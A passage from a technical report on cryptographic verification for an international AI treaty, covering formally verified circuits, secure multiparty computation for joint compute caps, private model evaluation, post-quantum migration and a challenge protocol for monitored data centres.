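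In many proof systems, a verification key serves the same purpose as the measurement in trusted hardware. The key is a short value calculated from the circuit, and it changes whenever the circuit does. For this reason, Zcash had to upgrade its whole network to correct Orchard, and two states would have to approve every correction together. A matching key or measurement doesn't show that the program is correct, because both sides may hold identical copies of a faulty one.

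### Machine-checked proofs and AI

Formal verification can rule out a missing equation. Someone writes down what the program should guarantee, and a proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof that the guarantee holds for all possible inputs. For the toy circuit, the theorem would be that if the equations hold, then A + B + C + D is at most 10. With equation 3 missing, nobody could prove this, because four records of 3 with T₃ = 1 are a counterexample.

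The theorem has to be about the code that runs. *Formally Verifying the Zcash Orchard Cryptographic Stack*, online by early May 2026, presents Lean proofs covering Orchard's main components, including the type of multiplication that contained the flaw. The proofs are about a model of the circuit written in Lean, but the equation was missing from the deployed Rust code. Weeks later, Taylor Hornby found the flaw by examining the deployed circuit.

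After the emergency repair, zkSecurity spent a week auditing the corrected circuit and produced a Lean proof that covers all of it. The auditors translated the code into Lean by hand, with help from AI, and had no mechanical guarantee that the translation was faithful. They give the example of a hash function that Orchard uses, which mishandles empty messages. The AI-written translation required every message to contain something, so the proof succeeded without revealing the error. Orchard never hashes an empty message, so the error did no harm there, but it might in another system that used the same function. zkSecurity has since been working on a version that a computer can match to the real circuit.

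By then, AI had also changed how people search for flaws. The company Shielded Labs had hired Hornby in April 2026 to look for weaknesses in Zcash. On 28 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, and Hornby used it to find the Orchard flaw the next day. He also used the model to write a working attack, which he tried only on a private test network. Hornby already knew Zcash well and had built his own software to direct the model, so the episode doesn't show that a novice could have done the same. zkSecurity's own AI scanner flagged two more weaknesses during its audit, including the one with empty messages, but neither affected Orchard.

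Formal verification became faster too. Zcash's developers said that AI had reduced years of work to a few weeks (The Block, *ZEC jumps 12% as Zcash nears mathematical proof against hidden counterfeit bugs*, 2026). On 28 July, 60 days after Hornby's discovery, they opened a formally verified replacement pool called Ironwood and restricted Orchard to withdrawals. Sean Bowe, a Zcash co-founder, announced that this had eliminated every source of undetectable counterfeiting (The Block, *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability*, 2026), which is true only if the developers stated the right theorem.

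Writing the theorem is a large part of the work. Nethermind took about fourteen weeks to verify the security of Intmax2, another blockchain system, and spent the first seven expressing the concepts in the Intmax2 paper in Lean. AI can speed this up, but both states' experts would still have to read the final statement and agree that it matches the treaty. For a cap on operations, the statement could fit on a page. For a proof of training, it would take many more pages, because it would have to cover the zkVM, the compiler and the order in which each type of chip adds its numbers.

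Engineers have begun verifying some of these parts. *Grant Application*, a request for funding from the Zcash community, describes work for the Ethereum Foundation that verified some of the arithmetic in Plonky3, a library for building hash-based proofs. Until someone has verified the rest, a treaty's checking program may contain flaws that the Prover's own AI systems could find before the Verifier does. The Verifier would need to search the program for flaws with the best models available before accepting any verdict, and search again whenever better models appeared.

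## Computing a joint verdict from both sides' secrets

In most of the checks described so far, only the Prover has secrets, and the rule is public. Other rules would depend on secrets from both states, such as a single cap on the two countries' combined training or a ban on either using more than twice as much computing as the other. Each state would then be both Prover and Verifier. A zero-knowledge proof would not be enough, because whoever makes one has to know all the numbers it covers, and neither state would know the other's.

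Negotiators could sometimes avoid the problem by dividing a joint cap into national quotas, so that each state proves separately that it kept to its own. But a state could not then transfer unused quota without revealing that it had some to spare. Scher and Thiergart expect that countries may want to evaluate each other's models, for instance to check that AI capabilities are advancing slowly. If both the model and the test are secret, this check cannot be split into separate national proofs, because the score depends on one state's weights and the other's questions.

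Secure multiparty computation handles all of these cases in principle. The parties exchange messages that look random and learn only the agreed result, as if a trustworthy outsider had collected the secrets and announced the verdict.

### Adding totals that neither side reveals

Suppose the joint cap is 10^26 operations. The United States has used 3.8×10^25 and China 5.5×10^25. In units of 10^24, the totals are 38 and 55, and the cap is 100. The two states agree to use arithmetic that wraps around to 0 at 1,000.

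The United States picks a random number, 712, sends it to China and keeps 326, because 712 + 326 = 1,038, which wraps round to 38. China picks 204, sends it to the United States and keeps 851, because 204 + 851 = 1,055, which wraps round to 55. Cryptographers call these pieces shares. Each state then adds up the shares it holds.

| | Share of the US total | Share of China's total | Sum of shares |
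|---|---|---|---|
| United States holds | 326 | 204 | 530 |
| China holds | 712 | 851 | 563 |
| Both together | 38 | 55 | 93 |

China learns nothing from the 712, because the United States chose it at random, and the United States likewise learns nothing from the 204. Each state then added its shares without sending another message. But if the two states revealed 530 and 563, both would learn that the sum was 93, and the United States could subtract its own 38 to get China's 55. They have to find out whether the sum is above 100 without revealing the sum itself.

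Even the verdict alone reveals some information. If the verdict is "under the cap", the United States can infer that China used no more than 62. No protocol can prevent this, because the United States needs only the verdict and its own total to work it out.

### Why comparison takes more messages

Addition is easy because each state can do its part alone. Multiplication is harder. If the United States holds x₁ and y₁, and China holds x₂ and y₂, then

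(x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂) = x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ + x₂y₂,

and each of the two middle terms combines a number that only the United States has with one that only China has.

The usual solution uses up a set of random numbers from an earlier preparation stage. Suppose the states already hold shares of 10, 20 and their product, 200, although neither state knows any of the three values. To multiply a shared 6 by a shared 7, they reveal the differences 6 − 10 = −4 and 7 − 20 = −13. These say nothing about the 6 and the 7, because the 10 and the 20 were random. Then

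6 × 7 = 200 + (−4 × 20) + (−13 × 10) + (−4 × −13) = 42.

Both states know the −4 and the −13, so each can calculate its share of the right-hand side without the other's help. Each multiplication requires an exchange of messages and a fresh set of prepared numbers.

A comparison takes many multiplications, because whether 530 and 563 add up to more than the cap depends on the carries between digits, and each state sees only its own digits. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* (Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues) describes a practical method. The parties mask the difference between the two values with a large random number that none of them knows, and reveal the result. They then remove the random number one binary digit at a time, still working on shares and using multiplications to compute the carries. For 32-bit numbers, this took fewer than 20 rounds of messages, or fewer than ten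 with a refinement.

### Garbled circuits

Two parties can also reduce the question to a comparison of two numbers. China subtracts its 55 from the cap and gets 45, so the joint total is over the cap only if the other party's 38 is greater than 45. This is the "millionaires' problem", in which two people want to know who is richer without disclosing their wealth. Andrew Yao's two-party method, the garbled circuit, solves it as follows.

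1. The United States writes the comparison as a circuit of simple logic gates, such as AND, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. For every wire it makes two random keys, one standing for 0 and the other for 1.
2. For each gate, it encrypts four messages, one for each combination of inputs. Each message contains the key for the correct output, and opening it takes both of the matching input keys. The United States shuffles the four messages and sends them.
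3. It also sends the keys for the binary digits of its own number, 38. China can't tell which of them stand for 0 and which for 1.
4. China collects the keys for its own number, 45, by oblivious transfer. In this procedure China receives one of the two keys for each digit, and the United States does not learn which one.
5. China now has one key for every input wire, so it can open exactly one message at each gate. It works through the circuit to a final key, looks up whether that key means "over" or "under", and tells the United States.

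*EXTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) points out that Yao's method needs the same number of rounds of messages however complicated the calculation is. In the main alternative based on shares, the number of rounds grows with the longest chain of steps that depend on one another. Extra rounds would slow a calculation between Washington and Beijing, because the messages in each round have to cross an ocean.

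China can't read the circuit it is evaluating, so the United States could send one that outputs a digit of China's number instead of the verdict. The remedy is random checking, similar to the lottery for radiation detectors in warhead inspections. The United States prepares ten garbled circuits, and China picks nine at random and demands all their keys. If those nine are correct, China evaluates the tenth. If one of the ten circuits is bad, China has a 90% chance of catching it, which may be enough to deter a covert adversary.

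### Two rivals and no honest majority

A protocol's running time depends on how its designers expect the parties to cheat. A semi-honest party follows the instructions but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives, while a malicious party may send anything. In *The Final Security Frontier*, Brandon, Stillman and colleagues timed a joint calculation by three satellites that inspect an object together. It took 0.28 seconds with protection against semi-honest partners and 2.7 seconds with protection against malicious ones.

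The number of participants who might cheat also matters. Three parties can split a secret so that any two shares reveal it but one alone does not, so if one party drops out, the other two can finish the calculation. With two rivals, a single cheater is half of the participants, and either side can stop the calculation.

Reinhold and colleagues assume the worst case for arms control, in which every party but one may be malicious. Their system, ExTRUST, finds software flaws that at least two states have secretly stockpiled for hacking. A shared flaw is less valuable as a weapon and endangers those states' own computers, so they might agree to disclose it.

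A third country could supply the missing majority, but any two of the three could pool their shares and read everything, so each rival would have to believe that the third country was not working for the other. Reinhold and colleagues doubt that all states would accept even a United Nations body as a trusted third party.

With a garbled circuit, China learns the verdict first and could disconnect before passing it on. In 1986 Richard Cleve proved that two-party protocols cannot in general guarantee fairness, meaning that either both sides get the result or neither does. For two decades cryptographers believed that this ruled out fairness for every calculation of interest. *Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay and colleagues, 2008) showed that the millionaires' problem is an exception if the range of possible values is small.

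In their protocol, each side receives the verdict in the round that matches its own number, so the United States would get it in round 38 and China in round 45. If one side quits, the other works out the verdict itself, using the round number in place of the quitter's secret. Suppose the United States learns in round 38 that the total is under the cap and quits in round 40. China compares 40 with its own 45 and also gets "under". If the American number had been 60, China would have learned in round 45 that the total was over. If China had then quit in round 50, the United States would have compared 60 with 49, the last round China completed, and reached the same verdict.

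This fairness takes longer to achieve as the numbers become more exact. Counting in units of 10^24 operations takes 100 rounds, or 20 seconds at 0.2 seconds per round. Counting in units of 10^20 takes a million rounds, which is more than two days.

In a model test, the two sides can arrange for only the Verifier to receive the score, so the Prover never sees a result it might want to suppress. A Prover that expected a bad score could still stop the test halfway and blame the network, so the treaty would have to set how many interrupted tests count as a failure.

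### Beet contracts and satellites

The first large practical use of multiparty computation was an auction in Denmark on 14 January 2008. Farmers wanted to trade contracts to grow sugar beet for Danisco, the country's only beet processor. They were reluctant to show Danisco their bids, which would reveal how productive their farms were, but Danisco administered the contracts and the auction could not go ahead without it. So three computers acted together as the auctioneer, one each for Danisco, the growers' association and the research project behind the system.

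According to Bogetoft and colleagues, 1,229 bidders stated how much they would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices. Three ordinary laptops processed the resulting numbers, about 9 million in all, as secret shares. The laptops could add up supply and demand at every price without exchanging messages. They needed about 12 comparisons to find the price at which the two matched, and each comparison halved the range of possible prices. Bidders traded rights to produce about 25,000 tons, and the organisers later ran the auction again.

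The auction was easier than a treaty check because none of the three organisations seriously suspected the others of attacking the system, so semi-honest security with an honest majority was enough. The bids were also offers rather than claims of fact, so a farmer who entered a misleading bid might have had to trade at it. A state that enters a false total, by contrast, loses nothing unless someone finds out.

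Satellite operators are more like two rival states. They want to avoid collisions but don't want to disclose their exact orbits. In 2010 the US military research agency DARPA asked cryptographers to develop protocols for them, as Scientific American reported. Because the protocols are public, each operator can write its own software instead of trusting someone else's.

Kamm and Willemson (2013), in *Secure Floating-Point Arithmetic and Private Satellite Collision Analysis*, showed that such a calculation was feasible. It is much harder than comparing two totals, because the probability of a collision comes from a double integral that needs high precision. Hemenway, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities*, ran it between two operators, with no third party, in a few minutes on a laptop. Brandon and colleagues ran a different calculation,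 for steering two nearby satellites apart, in 7.38 seconds on a radiation-tolerant computer, assuming semi-honest operators.

Brandon and colleagues also criticise earlier work for hiding too much. Ground stations can measure a satellite's position accurately, so hiding the position wastes computing power. The data on sensor errors does need protection, because it can reveal the satellite's design. Treaty negotiators could save computing power in the same way. Baker and colleagues consider declarations of who owns AI chips less sensitive than those about how the owners use them, so the number of chips could be a public input and only the usage would have to stay in shares.

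### Running a secret model on secret questions

Running a language model is a far larger calculation, and it involves many of the steps that multiparty computation handles worst, such as the exponentials between matrix multiplications. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that run such models on protected data. The table gives its figures for three systems and its projections for a model with 405 billion parameters, the same size as the model in the training example.

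| System | Participants | Time per token, 7–13 billion parameters | Data exchanged per token | Projected time per token, 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two parties and a dealer | 23–38 seconds | 12–19 GB | 6.4 minutes |
| PUMA | Three parties | 164 seconds | 2.1 GB | 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee | Two parties | 832 seconds | 5.6 GB | 13 hours |

Without protection, a single server produces a token from a 70-billion-parameter model in tens of milliseconds. Das and colleagues project that the protected versions would take 1,000 to 100,000 times as long.

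Only BumbleBee works without a third participant. At its projected speed, a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each answered with one token, would take about a year and a half if run one question after another. SIGMA relies on a dealer, a third participant who prepares random keys for the two states. It looks much faster partly because its times leave out the dealer's work. The keys came to between 255 and 419 gigabytes per query for the models tested, and would reach about 4.9 terabytes for a model with 405 billion parameters. A dealer who secretly helped one side could expose the other's secrets, so two rival states would first have to find a dealer they both trusted.

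All three systems assume semi-honest parties, as do 55 of the 62 that Das and colleagues reviewed. Only four of the 62 protect against malicious parties, so rival states should expect more overhead than these systems report. Only seven keep the model's calculations exact. Most simplify them, so the tested model may score differently from the real one.

The figures are rough because researchers measure different things. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) puts BumbleBee at about eight minutes per token, while the table gives 832 seconds, or nearly 14 minutes. Of 1,891 possible pairs of systems, Das and colleagues found only one that allowed a direct comparison.

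Progress has also slowed. The largest model run under full cryptographic protection of this kind has remained at 13 billion parameters since 2024. *FuseFSS* (2026) cut the time to run BERT-large, a small model from 2018, on a 128-token text from 4.0 to 3.0 seconds. The two servers still exchanged 2.4 gigabytes and used 37 gigabytes of prepared keys.

Homomorphic encryption, which lets one party calculate on another's data without decrypting them, needs far fewer messages. But for a model with 7 to 13 billion parameters, Das and colleagues put the processing time for a single request at about 28 minutes per token, or 52 seconds per token when the system processes 32 requests together.

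Enclaves are a much faster substitute. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on secret safety questions, some from the industry consortium MLCommons and some from Singapore's AI safety institute. A 2024 pilot had used only GPT-2 and five sample questions. The new test ran in an enclave on an Nvidia H100, and the paper cites earlier work to put the overhead at under 5%.

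Both sides in the Google test had to approve the code before it ran. A party could hide part of its code, but the hidden part could use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Google owned the model and the cloud servers, so the evaluators relied on the chip makers not to help Google cheat. Reinhold and colleagues reject enclaves for their own system because states would have to rely on chip makers in the same way.

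### False totals and how to prevent them

Multiparty computation gives the right verdict only for the numbers the states enter. The United States could enter 20 instead of the true figure, 38, and the protocol would still run normally.

A state can also use a false input to learn the other side's secret. If the United States enters 50 and the verdict is "over", it learns that China's total is more than 50. It could find the exact total in seven checks by entering invented numbers that halve the remaining range each time. Reinhold and colleagues describe a similar attack on an early prototype of their system, in which a state submits a guess about a software flaw to see whether anyone else holds it.

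Commitments prevent this kind of fishing. Each state would commit to its total before the first check and prove in zero knowledge that it had entered the committed number, so it would have to use the same number every time. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* applies the idea to nuclear weapons. A state commits at the outset to a complete declaration of its military sites and weapons, then discloses the contents in stages. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) adds zero-knowledge proofs that a state's committed warhead records obey the treaty's limits.

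A state could still commit to a false total at the start, so the total should come from a measurement. *A Software-Based Information Barrier for Nuclear Arms Control* describes a prototype from Sandia National Laboratories that takes readings from a mock treaty item and records them in encrypted form. Inspectors can evaluate the encrypted readings later, wherever they choose, without seeing the original readings.

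For AI training, metering hardware on the chips could sign each state's total, though nobody has built a working version. The joint program would check both signatures before adding the totals. This would take much more computation than the comparison, which needs only about one AND gate per binary digit, because the hash function in a typical signature needs tens of thousands. Alternatively, each state could prove separately, in zero knowledge, that its committed total carries a valid signature, so the joint program would have only the sum to check.

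## How long the cryptography must last

Nearly every method described so far relies on mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly, and a treaty might depend on those problems staying hard for decades. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970, six years before the first published paper on public-key cryptography. An AI treaty that began in 2027 and lasted as long as that treaty has would still be in force in the 2080s. In December 2026, two AI companies announced that some of the cryptography now in use has mathematical weaknesses.

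### What the companies disclosed

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators and suppliers of the most sensitive US government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Its press release refers to recent discoveries, reported by AI companies, that affect some of the cryptography now in use (NSA, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed this to journalists the next day. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) reported for The Record that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer.

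On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about the weaknesses, which researchers at the two companies had found separately in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, but they do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both will move their systems to the NIST standards by the middle of 2027, years earlier than planned.

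Neither the companies nor the agencies have disclosed which algorithms are weaker, by how much, or what an attack would cost. The companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (6 December 2026) did not identify the algorithms, but described the statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic collapse was imminent.

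Anthropic had caused some confusion on 30 November by publishing a quantum attack on the post-quantum standards themselves. That work is unrelated and has no practical use. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and that three companion papers support the security of lattices, the mathematics behind the standards.

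### The case against 256-bit elliptic curves

Outside experts mostly suspect that the December weaknesses concern elliptic curves. An elliptic-curve key pair consists of a secret number and a public point, which the owner gets by adding a fixed starting point to itself that many times. Finding the secret number from the public point is the same kind of puzzle as recovering 12 from 18 in the ceremony example. For P-256, a common curve that uses 256-bit numbers, the best published attack takes about 2^128 steps. A machine doing 10^15 steps a second would need about 10^16 years. A new method that took 2^80 steps would cut that to 38 years, and one that took 2^64 steps would cut it to five hours.

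The NSA's technical advisory lists algorithms that operators should look for in their systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, notes that the list includes 256-bit curves and pairing-based cryptography but not RSA, an older system based on the difficulty of factoring. He concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified long-key RSA and a larger curve, P-384, so the list might have looked the same without a new attack.

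Browser makers' plans are stronger evidence. Google Chrome will stop trusting P-256 keys held by certificate authorities on 15 March 2027, according to int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026). Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, points out that Chrome will still accept 2,048-bit RSA keys for the same purpose, although P-256 was once considered stronger. The security expert Bruce Schneier has also heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 is broken, but he cautions that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than other people.

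The evidence on RSA conflicts. bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the findings did not break 2,048-bit RSA. But Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who, after a briefing, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk. Treaty drafters would be wise to avoid 256-bit curves and treat RSA and P-384 as temporary.

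Withholding the details would create a problem under a treaty. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies consulted the US government on what to disclose and when, and that Britain learned of the discovery through classified channels. China was presumably not briefed. If the attack is practical, a government that knows how it works could forge or decrypt messages while its rival still trusts the algorithm.

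### Forged verdicts and exposed secrets

If an algorithm is broken, a Prover may be able to forge verdicts from then on (a loss of soundness), or a Verifier may be able to read records it has already collected (a loss of secrecy).

Verdicts from before the break remain good evidence, because nobody could have forged them at the time. But the Verifier may not know when the break happened, since the December weaknesses have always existed and another state's mathematicians could have found them first. As with a faulty checking program, the remedy is to produce a new verdict on the same records with a sound algorithm.

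Secrecy can't be restored once it is lost. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to decrypt later, and Hurst observes that upgrading both ends of a connection next year won't protect a copy recorded today. Under a treaty, such copies might include training records sent to an enclave. A model's weights would probably lose much of their value as better models appeared, but evidence of its military uses could stay sensitive for decades.

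A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows how differently the two failures depend on time. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the algorithm, and z the years until someone can break it. Secrets are at risk if

x + y > z,

whereas forgery becomes possible only if y > z. For records that must stay secret for 20 years, a replacement that takes eight years and a break after ten, the Prover could never forge a verdict. But the Verifier could read traffic recorded today after only ten years, half the time the Prover needed.

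Both y and z are hard to predict. US government agencies had until December 2009 to add signatures to their internet address records, but Hurst notes that some federal domains still lack them. As for z, researchers at Google estimated in March 2026 that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit curve within minutes. No known machine is close to that size, and the estimate doesn't include a date by which one might be built. Estimates of the number of qubits needed to break RSA fell from 20 million in 2019 to under a million in 2025. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to have switched by the end of 2030, but that is a planning deadline, not a forecast.

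Breaking the cryptography may not require a quantum computer. Valsorda infers that the December attack runs on ordinary computers, since the NSA reported no progress in quantum hardware that would make a quantum attack urgent.

### Which parts rest on elliptic curves

The table shows what the main components rely on. ML-DSA is NIST's general-purpose post-quantum signature standard. Its row lists the largest version, which the NSA requires for national security systems.

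| Component | What it relies on | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Signature in an Intel attestation | P-256 | 64 bytes |
| Signature in an AMD or Nvidia attestation | P-384 | 96 bytes |
| ML-DSA signature | Lattices | 4,627 bytes |
| Groth16 proof | A pairing-friendly elliptic curve | 128 bytes |
| Proof of sampled training (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | Hashes | about 200 kilobytes |
| FlashProve proof of one 1,024-token text | Hashes | 19 megabytes |
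| Merkle root | Hashes | 32 bytes |

An attack on P-256 would affect Intel's attestations first. Groth16 is exposed too, because the pairings it relies on normally use curves whose secret numbers are about 256 bits long, as Valsorda explains. Quantum computers would also threaten P-384. They would speed up attacks on hash functions much less, and a longer hash can offset that speed-up.

A hash-based proof of training is about 1,600 times the size of a Groth16 proof, but the extra size matters little to an inspector. A greater danger is that designers will reintroduce elliptic curves. The optional outer layer in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design would do this, as would a proof that a meter on the chip had signed the Prover's total with P-256. A Prover that could forge that signature could prove any total it chose.

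The damage a break would do to enclaves depends on what the attacker needs. int08h distinguishes attacks that require many signatures from one device, an enormous precomputed table, or only the public key. In the first case, limiting the number of reports from each chip would help. In the last, a Prover could attack the manufacturer's root key and certify as many imaginary chips as it wanted.

Garrett compares the cost of such an attack with the cost of physically extracting a key from a computer's security chip, which he puts at tens of thousands of dollars at most. If the mathematical attack is more expensive, it adds little to the danger. But it could still matter if the two sides guard the checking server, because guards can keep the Prover away from the chip but not from its public key.

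### Secrets that outlive a broken proof

A zero-knowledge proof can keep data private even after its soundness fails. In Groth16, for example, anyone who knows the ceremony's secret numbers can forge proofs without seeing the Prover's data, and these forgeries follow exactly the same probability distribution as honest proofs. An honest proof can therefore contain no information about the data beyond the truth of the statement. Breaking the curve in 2040 would let someone forge new proofs, but it would reveal nothing about the training records behind a proof from 2027.

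Cryptographers call this perfect zero knowledge. In statistical zero knowledge, the two distributions may differ, but so slightly that even an attacker with unlimited computing power would learn practically nothing. Computational zero knowledge is weaker because it protects the secret only from attackers with limited computing power. Hash-based proofs can be either statistical or computational, depending on how their designers mask the values and hide the commitments. A Prover that expects its secrets to matter for decades should ask for statistical zero knowledge.

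Encrypted traffic can't offer the same protection. The enclave must be able to recover the full training log from it, so anyone who records the traffic and later breaks the key exchange can recover the log too. The safest course is to send nothing over a network, and the Prover could instead carry its records into the guarded room on a disk.

Joint calculations contain both kinds of secret. The random share of 712 that the United States sent to China would stay safe forever. A garbled circuit is more fragile because common forms of oblivious transfer rely on elliptic curves to hide the keys that China did not choose. If China saved the messages and later broke the encryption, it could recover both keys for every digit of its own number. It could then run the saved circuit with made-up numbers until it found the American total.

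### Hiding and binding

A commitment has to hide the record from the Verifier and bind the Prover to it. One of these two properties always depends on limits to computing power. A small example, which again keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23, shows why.

To commit to the number 4, the Prover picks a random number, 2, and calculates

2^4 × 3^2 = 144,

which leaves a remainder of 6. It publishes the 6. The commitment hides perfectly, because for every number from 0 to 10 there is exactly one random number in the same range that would also have given 6. For instance, 2^7 × 3^3 = 3,456 leaves 6 too, so the Prover might equally have committed to 7.

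The same example also shows how the Prover could cheat. If the limit were 5, a Prover that had committed to 7 could open the commitment as 4. To do so, it must find which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 3. Here it is the eighth power, which anyone can find by trial. On a real elliptic curve, the equivalent search is supposed to be infeasible. This type of commitment, called a Pedersen commitment, therefore hides the number forever, but it prevents the Prover from opening it as a different number only until someone breaks the curve.

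The Prover can make the binding perfect by publishing a second value, the remainder of 2^2, which is 4. Only the random number 2 fits this value, and only the committed number 4 goes with that random number. However, anyone who can work back from the second value to the random number can also calculate the secret. This version, which resembles ElGamal encryption, therefore binds the Prover forever but hides the secret only until someone breaks the cryptography.

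No commitment scheme can be secure against both a Prover and a Verifier with unlimited computing power. If a commitment can be opened to two different records, the Prover can find the second one. If it can be opened to only one, the Verifier can try every possible record until it finds the match.

Perfect hiding is the better choice for a long treaty because the Verifier may keep its copy of the commitment indefinitely, so the hiding has to last as long as the secret matters. Binding has to last only until the two sides replace the commitment with a newer one. The hashed records in the training log can come close to perfect hiding if the Prover adds a long enough random number to each record before hashing it. If the random number has 512 bits, the hash has 256 bits, and the hash function behaves like a random function, then every possible record would produce the same hash when combined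 with any of a vast number of random numbers.

### Keys fixed in silicon

Nvidia fused elliptic-curve signing keys into the 16,384 H100s in the training example, and a software update can't change them. Chips also contain a fixed public key, or a hash of one, for checking the signature on their start-up software. If a Prover could forge that signature, it could load start-up software that reported false measurements. The NSA warns that such hardware may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and that owners may have to replace it.

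An update might add a post-quantum key alongside the old one. The chip would then have to sign the new key with the old one, and once the old key could be broken, a forger could register its own key in the same way. The two sides would have to register the new keys before then, or do it in person at the guarded server. A few servers are much easier to replace than thousands of enclaves, which is another reason to check samples on a few servers instead of training inside enclaves.

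Post-quantum signatures are beginning to appear in chip designs. The second version of Caliptra, the open root of trust, adds ML-DSA to its P-384 signatures. In October 2026, Intel announced plans to bring post-quantum cryptography to TDX, its technology for confidential virtual machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Intel will drop SGX, its older type of enclave, after the Diamond Rapids processors, but will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s, so inspectors would still encounter signatures that are not post-quantum for years.

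Post-quantum encryption is further ahead than post-quantum signatures. Whitehouse told reporters that it already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. Valsorda finds the signature scheme ML-DSA much less widely available than the combined key exchange that browsers use. If a treaty began soon, its parties could probably protect their communications first and would have to wait longer for new signatures in AI servers.

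### Replacing algorithms during a treaty

A treaty that named P-256 in its text might need a new round of ratification whenever mathematicians made progress in breaking it. Negotiators could instead list the algorithms in a technical annex that experts from both sides can amend. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the ability to switch algorithms, known as cryptographic agility, as a better measure of readiness than faith in any one algorithm. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) treats it as part of the move to post-quantum standards. The NSA recommends buying hardware with enough spare memory and processing power for future algorithms.

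Hurst points out that anyone who still accepts the old root key remains exposed to forgeries, even if they also trust its replacement. So besides adding a new algorithm, the annex would need to set a date after which the Verifier rejected every new verdict signed with the old one. It would also need an emergency procedure, because a state that has just lost confidence in an algorithm can't wait for an annual meeting. Until the replacement was ready, the two sides might have to fall back on guards and chip counts.

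The new post-quantum algorithms could fail too. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the NSA's haste because the algorithms are all relatively new. To reduce the risk, the chip signs each verdict with both P-384 and ML-DSA, and the Verifier accepts it only if both signatures are valid. If each algorithm had an independent 5% chance of failing during the treaty, the chance that both failed would be 1 in 400. The two signatures take up 4,723 bytes, and a third based only on hashes would add between 8 and 50 kilobytes, depending on the version. Larger signatures give a rigged chip more room to hide data.

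Pairing algorithms also works for encryption. The two ends of a connection combine an elliptic-curve key with a post-quantum one, so an eavesdropper has to break both. Unlike using several vendors' enclaves, this doesn't make leaks more likely, but it also doesn't help if someone extracts both keys from the chip.

If cryptographers began to doubt the hash function behind a Merkle root from 2027, the Prover would hash the same records with a newer function, give the Verifier the new root, and prove in zero knowledge that both roots cover the same records. It would have to do this before the old function is broken, because after that the Prover could substitute different records that match the old root and produce a valid proof for them.

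This is a small job for the four-record log. For the full training run, a single device hashing 10 gigabytes a second would need 94 days to read the 81 petabytes of saved weights. With 2,048 such devices, one for each server, the hashing would take a little over an hour, but the zero-knowledge proof would take far more computing. The Prover can avoid that proof by committing to every record with two unrelated hash functions from the start. If one function fails, the other still binds the Prover to the same records, and the two sides have time to add a third.

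## Combining the methods so that no chip needs both sides' trust

With today's chips, an enclave leaves at least one side relying on a foreign manufacturer, and a proof of training needs a network tap that both sides trust. Cankaya's 2026 draft for MIRI describes a system in which each state relies only on processors it made at home and uses them to check the other side's. The parts that both must accept, such as glass fibres and the walls of a room, contain no logic.

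Cankaya considers it close to impossible to build a processor that two rivals both trust. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. The change adds no circuits, and even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal it. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and he says they failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips.

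### One challenge from start to finish

Suppose a treaty lets a state run only approved models, and a monitored data centre answers a user's question. Months later, the Verifier could check that answer as follows.

1. The question and the answer cross a link with a network tap. The tap hashes the contents of the traffic in groups of packets, without working out where one message ends and the next begins.
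2. The hashes leave on a fibre that splits in two, so the Prover and the Verifier receive the same signal. Each side records the time of arrival itself, because a timestamp from the tap could hide a message in its last digits.
3. The Prover recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the tap sent nothing else. It stores the traffic and writes a manifest, which lists what each run of hashes stands for.
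4. The Verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to a sealed room in the Prover's data centre.
5. The Prover feeds the room the matching traffic, the manifest entries and the settings needed to repeat the calculation.
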